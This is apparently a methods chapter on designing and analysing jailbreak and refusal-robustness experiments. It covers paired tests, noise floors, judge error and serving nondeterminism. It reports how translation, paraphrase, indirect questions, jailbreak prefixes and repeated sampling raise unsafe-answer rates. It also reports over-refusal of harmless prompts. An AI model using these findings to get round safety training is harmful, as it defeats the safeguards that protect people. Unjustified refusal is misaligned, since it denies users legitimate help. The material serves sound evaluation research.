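The 370 seeds came from two public collections and covered physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Each seed had five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English version with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Zhou and colleagues sent each form to each model once, at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word, and at 0 the model is supposed to choose the most likely word every time. The table gives the percentage of seeds with unsafe answers.

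| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed languages | Indirect question | At least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

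Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original were significant after correction. The rewrite reduced unsafe compliance in five of them and increased it in the sixth, Chinese translation on GPT-4o-mini. No single rewrite produced the most unsafe compliance on every model.

A lower unsafe rate did not always mean more refusals. With Chinese prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers about half as often as with English ones, but it also refused less often, in 58.6 percent of cases instead of 71.4 percent. At least a third of its Chinese answers were neither refusals nor unsafe, compared with at most 29 percent of its English answers. Zhou and colleagues cut every answer off at 256 tokens (words or word fragments) and acknowledge that this may have removed the harmful part of some long answers. If the model took longer to reach that part in Chinese, the cutoff would make translation appear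 to reduce harm. The large drop for DeepSeek-V3 on indirect questions also may not reflect safer behavior, because nearly a fifth of those rewrites did not preserve the original intent.

The 14 comparisons without a significant result are weak evidence that the rewrites had no effect. Half of the 20 comparisons had 26 or fewer discordant pairs, and one had only 6. Even if all 6 had gone the same way, $p$ would have been 0.03 before correction. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with 26 discordant pairs, at least 78 percent must go the same way for the test to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect. That calculation fits the ordinary 5 percent threshold. At the 0.25 percent threshold that Holm's correction sets for the smallest $p$-value, the chance falls to about 48 percent.

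### Changes that cancel out

The average effect can be zero even when many answers change. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 56 of the 370 seeds in English and to 56 in Chinese, so the average effect of translation was zero. But every comparison had at least 6 discordant pairs, so at least three seeds must have changed from safe to unsafe and at least three from unsafe to safe. If 30 had changed in each direction, the average would still have been zero, although the label would have changed for 16 percent of the seeds. A study should therefore report the share of seeds that changed, $(b+c)/n$, alongside the average effect, $(b-c)/n$.

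Every rewrite lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall unsafe rate, yet 13.0 percent of the seeds were safe in the original form and unsafe in at least one rewrite. For the other four models, this share was between 5.4 and 9.2 percent. A benchmark that used only the original wording would have missed all of these failures.

These shares are harder to interpret than an average effect, because adding forms can only increase the number of seeds with at least one unsafe answer. A McNemar test comparing "unsafe in any form" with "unsafe in the original" would be meaningless, since no seed could be unsafe in the original but safe in every form. Chance alone also produces changes. If a model has probability $q$ of answering a seed unsafely, whatever the wording, two answers to that seed will get different labels with probability $2q(1-q)$. For $q = 0.5$, half of all pairs would be discordant even though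 the rewrite had no effect. This noise is equally likely to change a pair in either direction, so it does not bias the average effect, but it inflates the count of seeds that changed.

The experimenter therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how often the label changes when the same prompt is run again. Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts (seeds) five times at temperature 0 to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the answers varied (in 98 percent of DeepSeek-V3's repeats), but the safety label never changed for any of the 370 seeds (95 percent confidence interval for seeds becoming unsafe, 0 to 1 percent). Rewriting the prompts exposed new failures on 9.2 percent of seeds for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, so chance is a poor explanation for those failures in these two models at temperature 0.

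They did not measure a noise floor for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. The floor would probably be higher at the temperatures people normally use.

Failures in the five forms were also correlated. If they had been independent, 26 to 58 percent of seeds would have had at least one unsafe answer, depending on the model. Only 12 to 28 percent did, so some requests tended to fail in several forms. Three of the four rewrites also used the same translation software, so a flaw in it could affect all three. The indirect question did not use that software, and the three models with published figures gave new unsafe answers to it on 1.1 to 4.6 percent of seeds. Shared software therefore cannot account for every change, but this effect is much smaller than that of all four rewrites together.

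Zhou and colleagues applied the same four rewrites to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test of unjustified refusals, to see whether rewriting weakened safety in particular or made behaviour less stable in general. Between 6 and 18 percent of these prompts were answered in their original form but refused in at least one rewritten form. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new unsafe answers. This suggests general instability, but the harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, and the noise floor was measured only for harmful prompts. A better test would match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject.

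None of the five models is among the leading systems of late 2026. The closest evidence for newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from Uppaal and colleagues, who found mixed answers among paraphrases, but their test had no noise floor.

### Equal numbers of attempts

Repeating the original prompt five times also made the comparison fairer, because the rewrites gave each seed several chances to get an unsafe answer. If attempts are independent, a 10 percent chance of an unsafe answer per try becomes a $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent, chance of at least one over 20 tries. An experimenter who tried the original once and the rewrite 20 times would therefore find rates of 10 and 88 percent even if the rewrite had no effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's best-known results on the past tense, for example, count success over 20 attempts per request.

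An experimenter can also give one arm extra attempts without noticing. They might try several paraphrases of the rewrite but only one version of the original, or rerun prompts that return empty answers more often in one arm than in the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. The chance of failure in one attempt and the chance of at least one failure in 20 are different quantities, so comparing them gives little evidence about which prompt is more dangerous. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure what it is supposed to. The seeds must actually be harmful, and the judge must not be biased towards one arm.

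They found a clear failure of coherence in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023. One attack varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and had a success rate of 89 percent. The other searched for text to append to the prompt, and had a success rate of 31 percent. But the first rate was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, and the second on a single answer. A prompt with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

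To test how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 harmful prompts. They collected 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 settings and later added higher temperatures. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt rate also rose somewhat.

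The two measures can move separately because the second depends on how the chances of an unsafe answer are spread across prompts. Suppose a model always gives an unsafe answer to 20 of 100 prompts and never to the other 80. The rate is 20 percent whether each prompt gets one attempt or 49. If every prompt instead has a 20 percent chance, one attempt still gives 20 percent on average, but 49 attempts produce at least one unsafe answer to almost every prompt. In the Llama experiment, higher temperatures made an unsafe answer less likely for many prompts but raised the chance from almost zero to a small one for others, and many of those others produced an unsafe answer within 49 attempts.

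Repeating a prompt can therefore succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. On another set of 160 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best attack on that model reached 88 percent and most of the others stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeated sampling can raise the chance of at least one success on any model whose answers vary.

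Those 160 prompts also have a problem with measurement validity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break the usage policy the prompts were based on if answered in full. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. In a paired experiment, a harmless seed that the model answers in both arms adds to $n$ but not to the discordant counts. If a fifth of the seeds are like this, the measured effect is a fifth smaller than it would be for the harmful seeds alone.

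When answers vary from run to run, the safest approach is to run every prompt the same number of times in both arms and average the labels for each seed. If $\hat q_i(0)$ and $\hat q_i(1)$ are the shares of unsafe answers to the two forms of seed $i$, the average effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\hat q_i(1)-\hat q_i(0)\bigr].$$

This estimates the effect on a single attempt, and more runs only make the estimate more precise. The exact McNemar test no longer applies to these averages, but the experimenter can get a confidence interval by bootstrapping. This involves repeatedly drawing $n$ seeds at random from the set, with replacement, and recalculating the effect each time. Each draw has to keep all of a seed's runs together, because 20 answers to one request can't be treated as answers to 20 separate requests.

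### From these prompts and models to others

A confidence interval only accounts for the kinds of variation that the analysis treats as random. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the wider population. Likewise, a claim about harmful requests in general, not just the 370 tested, has to account for the other seeds that could have been chosen.

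Leaving out that variation can change a conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test made up of 89 computer tasks. The published intervals accounted only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they distinguished 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once the analysis also allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software around the model, it could not distinguish any of the 16 pairs.

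Seeds may also come in clusters. A rewrite will probably have similar effects on ten requests about the same kind of fraud, so they contain less information than ten unrelated requests. If each cluster has $m$ seeds and the effects within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is about $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent seeds. With 37 clusters of 10 seeds and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the 370 seeds give about as precise an average as 100 independent ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors that ignore such grouping can be too small by a factor of three or more. It recommends reporting the number of clusters and the correlation within them.

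Wordings are a sample too. An experiment on Chinese usually contains one translation of each seed, often from a single system, although another translator would have written different prompts. Messing therefore treats wordings, like test items, as random draws from those that could have been used. A simplified version of his variance formula, applied to the average effect, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V},$$

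where $V$ is the number of translation systems or templates and $\sigma_{\text{wording}}$ measures how much the effect varies between them. Suppose the seeds contribute a standard error of 1.3 points, as in the GPT-4o-mini example, and effects vary between translation systems with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total standard error is then 3.3 points with one system. Increasing the number of seeds to 10,000 would reduce it only to 3.0, but using four systems with the original 370 seeds would reduce it to 2.0.

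More data can make a study more misleading. In a simulation based on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, Messing scored the answers with one judge and one wording of its instructions, then calculated ordinary 95 percent intervals. The intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings about 95 percent of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording.

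Sampling more wordings helps only if they all make the same request. In a multiple-choice test, Messing found that differences between four wordings accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated accuracy. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many answers ran too long and were cut off. Including this wording and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share to 70 percent, but the increase would have come from a change in the task rather than from sensitivity to phrasing.

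Whether models are a sample depends on the claim. Messing usually treats them as fixed, because evaluators choose particular models deliberately and rarely want to generalize to others. That is reasonable for the claim that GPT-4o-mini gives more unsafe answers in Chinese. It is not reasonable for the claim that language models do so, because the next model may respond differently. A mixed-effects model, which combines a general effect with random variation between groups, can allow for this. Let $x$ be 0 for the original and 1 for the rewrite. The log-odds of an unsafe answer to seed $i$ from model $m$ are then

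$$\log\frac{P(Y_{im}=1)}{1-P(Y_{im}=1)} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_m + (\beta_1 + s_i + t_m)\,x.$$

The random intercepts, $u_i$ and $v_m$, allow some seeds and some models to have higher unsafe rates in both arms. The random slopes, $s_i$ and $t_m$, allow the effect of the rewrite to vary across seeds and models. Without random slopes, the analysis assumes that the rewrite shifts the log-odds by the same amount, $\beta_1$, for every seed and every model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises adding random slopes when the condition varies within items, as it always does in a paired experiment.

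Letting an effect vary by model and topic can greatly increase its standard error. In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated an effect from 43,113 answers by eleven models. When they treated the models as fixed, the estimate was 0.99 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.025, which put it about 40 standard errors from zero. When they let the effect vary by model and topic, the estimate was similar, at 1.02, but the standard error rose to 0.47. With only eleven models, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.02 to 2.06, just including zero. Collecting another 43,000 answers from the same models would hardly have narrowed that interval.

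The same problem appears in the Chinese results from Zhou and colleagues. Translation changed the unsafe rate by 5.9 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 for GPT-4o, 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −7.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3, an average of 0.2 points. If the 1,850 pairs were independent and each model had the median number of discordant pairs, the 95 percent interval would extend about 1.2 points either side of the average. Treating the five models as the sample widens it to 5.8 points either side. That is probably still too narrow, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Google, and models from one developer may behave alike. These data support a claim about GPT-4o-mini, but they do not show whether Chinese translation makes language models in general more or less likely to give unsafe answers.

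## What else could explain a difference between the two prompts?

When Zhou and colleagues translated 370 harmful requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's rate of unsafe answers rose by 5.9 percentage points, more than chance would plausibly produce. But the two conditions may have differed in more than language. The translation could have made the requests odder or vaguer, and the model or the judge could be less accurate in Chinese.

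Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call an edit of this kind a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with a particular wording. Changing a request's language or tense also changes its words, and two ways of wording the same change may have different effects. An experiment therefore needs a separate control for each rival explanation.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
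|---|---|---|
| The wording is longer, odder or simply different | Neutral paraphrase that changes as much text | The paraphrase has a similar effect |
| Any move away from the usual form changes the answers | The same factor moved the other way | Both moves have a similar effect |
| The model refuses less of everything | Benign twin with the same surface change | Refusals of the twins fall as well |
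| The model does not understand the prompt | A third label and a test of comprehension | Irrelevant or garbled answers become more common |
| The judge makes different errors in each arm | Human labels for a sample from each arm | The gap shrinks under the human labels |
| The serving system handled the arms differently | Both arms mixed together in one run | The gap appears only in separate runs |

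### Longer or odder wording

A neutral paraphrase control is a third version of each seed that changes the wording as much as the test version does but leaves the named factor alone. A medical experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why this control matters. They took 919 multiple-choice questions about patients from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and left out any in which gender was clinically relevant. They then swapped every gendered word and checked whether the model's answer changed. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's outputs) changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time, which looks like evidence that the patient's gender influences the diagnosis.

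In the control, gender stayed the same and GPT-5.2 reworded one sentence in each question, changing about the same share of the text. The model changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. This differs from the gender-swap rate by about seven questions out of 919, which chance could easily produce ($p = 0.27$). A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, 7.4 percent of the time after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase, and this difference was just significant ($p = 0.038$). Gender itself may therefore have affected the larger model, but the 1.4-point excess over the paraphrase is less than a fifth of the 7.4 percent.

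The paraphrase has to change as much text as the test version because models react more to larger edits. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of 100 patients and asked whether each could manage at home. The answer changed for 6 percent of patients when a paraphrase changed 5 percent of the text, and for 14 percent when it changed 60 percent. Their test of uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") shows how a poor match can mislead. The share of answers that changed was 12 percentage points higher with these phrases than with one added irrelevant sentence, but no higher than with a paraphrase that changed as much text.

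Running the same prompt several times does not replace the matched paraphrase as a control. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 of them the edit had a larger effect than repeated runs of the unedited prompt. In only two of those 14 did the edit also have a larger effect than the matched paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues' noise floor of zero rules out chance for the two models they tested, but not a general sensitivity to wording.

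However, finding no difference between an edit and a paraphrase is weaker evidence than it looks that the edit has no effect. With only 100 patients, these tests could easily miss a small effect. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, so the edit has to produce a larger difference to stand out. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

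The medical figures count every changed answer, whatever the direction, while the average effect $(b-c)/n$ lets random changes in opposite directions cancel out. In a refusal study, random changes can therefore distort a claim about how many seeds changed more than a claim about the average effect. If a study reports that 13 percent of seeds became unsafe after translation, readers need to know how many would have become unsafe after an ordinary rewording.

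Ordinary rewording can also shift the average. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of answering each seed unsafely in any wording, and the experimenter keeps only the seeds that it refused in the original. The unsafe rate is then zero for the originals and about 10 percent for any rewrite, including a neutral paraphrase. Something similar could happen without deliberate selection if developers had trained the model to refuse the exact wording of a public benchmark.

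To remove the effect of rewording, the experimenter subtracts the paraphrase's effect from that of the test version. If $R$ is the unsafe rate in each arm, the original cancels out:

$$(R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{original}}) - (R_{\text{paraphrase}} - R_{\text{original}}) = R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{paraphrase}}.$$

The test version should therefore be compared with the paraphrase, and an exact McNemar test can do this directly. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 13.5 percent of the Chinese prompts and 7.3 percent of the English paraphrases, so rewording does not explain the rise in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate fell by 12.1 points when the request became an indirect question, but it also fell by 5.1 points after a plain paraphrase, so rewording could account for about two fifths of the drop. These comparisons are rough because nobody matched the paraphrases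 to the other rewrites for the amount of text changed. No English paraphrase could match a translation, which changes every word.

### A claim of legal authority

Adding text to a prompt changes its length and tone as well as its content. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested whether small models refuse more often when a user claims to be a lawyer. They used 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, with 200 in each of five categories such as violence and illegal activity. They tested each prompt alone and with each of three prefixes. Two prefixes introduced the user, one as a defence lawyer and the other as legal counsel at a national supreme court. The third was a known jailbreak, which tells the model that its usual restrictions do not apply. The table shows average refusals per 200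 prompts in English, calculated from the pooled results.

| Model | No prefix | Lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 22 | 26 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 21 | 30 | 44 | 19 |
| Apertus 8B | 11 | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Both claims of authority significantly raised refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus. Qwen rarely refused in any condition, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the small rise in Qwen's refusals with the lawyer prefix is significant (the corrected $p$-value in the results table is 0.045).

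Kucherenko and colleagues then rewrote the prefixes, matching them in length and style, and repeated the test on the 200 prompts about sexual topics. Llama refused 11 and 12 times with the two wordings of the lawyer claim, and 15 and 16 times with the two wordings of the supreme-court claim. Gemma refused 43 and 34 times with the two supreme-court wordings. Rewording changed Apertus's refusals much more, from 34 to 57 for the lawyer claim and from 29 to 55 for the supreme-court claim. The paper gives no counts for Qwen in this test, or for Gemma with the lawyer claim.

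The repeat test shows that the effect does not depend on one exact sentence. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the authority claim itself drives the effect, but every paraphrase kept that claim. They did not test a neutral prefix of the same length and formality, such as one that introduces the user as a choir conductor at a national broadcaster. The jailbreak prefix is a partial substitute for that control. It did not raise Gemma's refusals, so added text alone does not make Gemma refuse more. But it did raise refusals in Llama and Apertus, and it differs from the authority claims in many ways besides its lack of legal content.

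The Apertus results also weaken finer comparisons. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with the authority claimed, because the supreme-court prefix led to more refusals on average than the lawyer prefix. In Apertus it led to fewer. In the repeat test, the original wordings of the two claims differed by only 5 refusals, while different wordings of the same claim differed by 23 and 26. The comparison between languages has the same weakness. With the supreme-court prefix translated into French, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4 to 25.1 percent, but in German it rose only from 1.9 to 3.5 percent. The difference may be due to the languages or to the particular sentences the translation software produced. Testing several wordings in each language would help to separate these explanations.

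The effect of a prefix also depends on the requests. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss court judgments. Llama refused 18.8 percent of the English paragraphs without a prefix and 69.0 percent with the supreme-court prefix. Gemma, which had roughly doubled its refusals on the benchmark, refused 0.5 percent without the prefix and 0.1 percent with it.

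### Any change at all

A model may have learned to refuse requests in their most common form, so that any departure from that form lowers refusals. An experimenter who tests only the past tense, for instance, could mistake the effect of unfamiliar wording for an effect of the past tense. To control for this, the experimenter can also change the same factor in the other direction, in this case by adding future-tense requests.

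If the factor has a true opposite, a little algebra separates the two effects. Let $\theta$ be the effect of moving the factor in one direction and $\delta$ the effect of making any change. The observed effects of the forward and backward moves are then

$$F = \delta + \theta, \qquad B = \delta - \theta,$$

so $\theta = (F-B)/2$ and $\delta = (F+B)/2$. Suppose translating English requests into Chinese raises the unsafe rate by 8 points, and translating requests originally written in Chinese into English lowers it by 2. The effect of language is then 5 points, and the other 3 come from translation as such. This assumes that both effects are the same for the two sets of seeds, which is more plausible if the sets cover the same kinds of harm in the same proportions.

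Yang and colleagues swapped gender in both directions to study bias in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half about men and half about women, and asked for each person's profession. They swapped the gender in every biography and coded swaps to female as +1 and swaps to male as −1, so that an effect common to both would largely cancel out. Making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did, because the model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 did not alter its choice.

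Counts of refusals can hide small effects in the same way. A model that almost always refuses a request in English may refuse it slightly less often in Chinese, and one answer per prompt would rarely show the difference. Yang and colleagues could measure small shifts because they had the probability of each multiple-choice option. For free-form answers from a commercial model, the nearest equivalent is to run each prompt many times and estimate how often the model refuses.

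### A general shift in refusing

If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Chinese, it may be worse at recognizing harm in Chinese, or it may refuse fewer Chinese requests of all kinds. A benign twin helps distinguish these explanations. It is a harmless request on the same subject as the harmful one, with similar wording and the same surface change, in this case translation into Chinese. For example, a request for help writing a fraudulent invoice might be paired with one for help writing a genuine invoice.

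Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from background noise, gives a way to analyse the results. Imagine that the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. If the scores for harmful requests and for their twins follow normal distributions of equal width, the distance between the two averages is

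$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate for harmful requests}) - z(\text{refusal rate for benign twins}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The measure $d'$ describes how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. Raising or lowering the threshold changes both refusal rates but leaves $d'$ alone.

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of the twins in English, which gives a $d'$ of 2.56. In Chinese, it refuses 80 percent of the harmful requests, but that figure alone doesn't show why the rate is lower. If the model also refuses 4 percent of the Chinese twins, $d'$ is about the same, and the model is more willing to answer both kinds of request in Chinese. If it refuses 20 percent of the twins, $d'$ falls to 1.68, and the model is worse at telling the two kinds apart in Chinese.

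Subtracting percentages would be misleading. In the first case, refusals fall by 10 points for the harmful requests and by only 6 for the twins, which looks like some extra loss of safety even though a lower threshold explains both. But the $d'$ calculation depends on the assumed shape of the curves and becomes unreliable when a refusal rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, so reporting all four refusal rates alongside it is safer.

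The legal-prefix experiment included only harmless requests, so it cannot show whether claims of authority made the models more cautious in general or worse at judging which requests were harmful. Pairing each prompt with a matching harmful one would settle this. A full design needs six prompts per seed: an original, a test version and a neutral paraphrase, each in harmful and harmless form.

### Failure to understand

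A model that cannot understand a prompt will rarely give usable help with it. A study that counts only unsafe answers will therefore treat the model's confused answers as safe, while one that counts only refusals will treat them as unsafe. To avoid both errors, a study needs at least three labels: refusal, unsafe compliance and failure to understand. The third covers answers that are garbled, address a different question or only repeat the prompt.

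Counting a different label can reverse a conclusion. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer refusals and fewer unsafe answers in Chinese, so counting refusals would make it seem less safe in Chinese, while counting unsafe answers would make it seem safer. Some answers need a fourth label, because a model can understand a harmful request and respond with a warning or harmless general information.

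If a model understands a share $u$ of the prompts, gives unsafe answers to a share $v$ of those, and never helps with prompts it doesn't understand, its attack success rate is $u \times v$. Suppose it understands 98 percent of the English prompts and answers 20 percent of those unsafely, for a rate of about 20 percent. In a language it reads poorly, it might understand 30 percent and answer 60 percent of those unsafely, for a rate of 18 percent. The second language appears slightly safer, although the model is three times as likely to help when it understands the request. A later model with the same safety training but better reading skills could have an attack success rate of nearly 60 percent in that language.

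Dropping the prompts that the model misunderstood would leave an easier set in one arm and a fuller set in the other, because the model will probably understand the simplest requests best. Including only seeds that the model understands in both arms keeps the pairing, but the result then applies only to those seeds.

Experimenters also have to measure comprehension separately from the answer to the harmful prompt, because "I can't help with that" might be an informed refusal or a stock reply to an unreadable message. Asking the model to restate the harmful request is not a reliable test either, because it may refuse. If the model correctly answers a benign twin, a harmless request in the same language or encoding, it can probably read the harmful one.

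Labelling these answers correctly is hard. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a harmful answer as one that is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for it. It tested nearly 20 scoring methods on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and answers, including answers that were safe, irrelevant or useless. Language-model judges tended to overrate the harmfulness of answers that agree to help but contain nothing useful, even when told to count them as harmless. Two older methods, ROUGE and METEOR, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, did better overall. If a surface change makes a model produce more empty promises of help, a language-model judge may report a rise in unsafe compliance that did not happen.

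### Errors of the judge

A judge that makes the same errors in both arms usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. A judge that makes different errors in each arm can create an effect from nothing. Let $\theta$ now be the share of answers in an arm that are truly unsafe. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as not unsafe. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the observed rate as

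$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term counts the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Suppose 10 percent of answers are truly unsafe in both English and Chinese, and the judge's sensitivity is 90 percent in both. Its specificity is 99 percent in English but 90 percent in Chinese. The observed rates are

$$p_{\text{English}} = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.099,$$
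$$p_{\text{Chinese}} = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.18.$$

The study would report 9.9 percent for English and 18 percent for Chinese, a gap of 8.1 points, although the model behaved identically. In general, when the true rate is the same in arms A and B, the false effect is

$$p_B - p_A = \theta\,(q_{1B} - q_{1A}) + (1-\theta)(q_{0A} - q_{0B}).$$

When unsafe answers are rare, a difference in specificity creates a larger false effect than an equal difference in sensitivity, because the second term applies to the many safe answers. Here, a 9-point difference in specificity creates a false effect of 8.1 points, while a 9-point difference in sensitivity would create one of 0.9 points.

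Significance tests do not rule out judge error. With 1,000 seeds, if the same 100 are truly unsafe in both languages and the judge's errors are independent, the discordant pairs would split about 98 to 17, and the exact McNemar test would give a $p$-value far below one in a billion. The labels would indeed differ between the languages, but only because of the judge's errors.

A judge may be less accurate in one arm, for example because it reads one language less well or because the surface factor changes the style of the answers. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on refusals with the same meaning in different styles, including pirate speech and archaic English. The average safety scores were all above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for some prompts, changing the style of the refusal moved the score by more than 0.9.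 If an archaic question gets an archaic refusal, the judge may not recognize it as a refusal.

If the experimenter knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists first used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1 - \hat q_0)}.$$

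The hats mark estimates, and the error rates come from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. In the example, the formula gives 10 percent for both arms if it uses each arm's own error rates. Applying the English error rates to the Chinese answers gives $(0.18 - 0.01)/0.89$, or 19.1 percent. A correction based on English answers alone therefore widens the false gap from 8.1 to 9.1 points.

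Fiedler found the same danger in comparisons between models. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate one appear more accurate, with high apparent confidence. The correction divides by Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, so a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B.

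An experimenter should therefore have people label answers from both arms, ideally without knowing which arm each answer came from. The sample has to be large enough to reveal differences in the judge's specificity that matter. With 100 safe answers per arm, a judge with 99 percent specificity in one arm and 90 percent in the other would raise about 1 and 10 false alarms, a visible difference. At 99 and 97 percent, it would raise about 1 and 3. That gap could easily be chance, but the difference in specificity could still create a false effect of 1.8 points. Zhou and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 55 Chinese answers, a sample that could miss a difference of that size.

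### The serving system

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on how a server processes it. Servers save time by computing answers to several requests at once, in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition, and the size of the batch can change that order. If the model is almost equally likely to begin a refusal or an answer with its next word, this slight difference can decide which one it writes, even at temperature 0.

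*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured this with three small models and 31,410 scored answers. When the batch conditions changed, the label changed for 0.51 percent of safety prompts and 0.14 percent of ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. Much of this difference, which made refusals look unusually fragile, came from the scoring. Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were refusals in slightly different words. The corrected rate for safety prompts was about 0.16 percent.

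A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than others. Labels changed on 0 to 2.39 percent of safety prompts, depending on the model, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

To test whether the arithmetic was responsible, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed in earlier tests. With the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 22 labels changed. None changed with a batch-invariant mode, which keeps the order of the calculations the same whatever the batch size. The first result is not a typical rate, because Kadadekar had chosen these prompts for their instability, but the drop to zero is good evidence that the order of the arithmetic caused the changes on that system.

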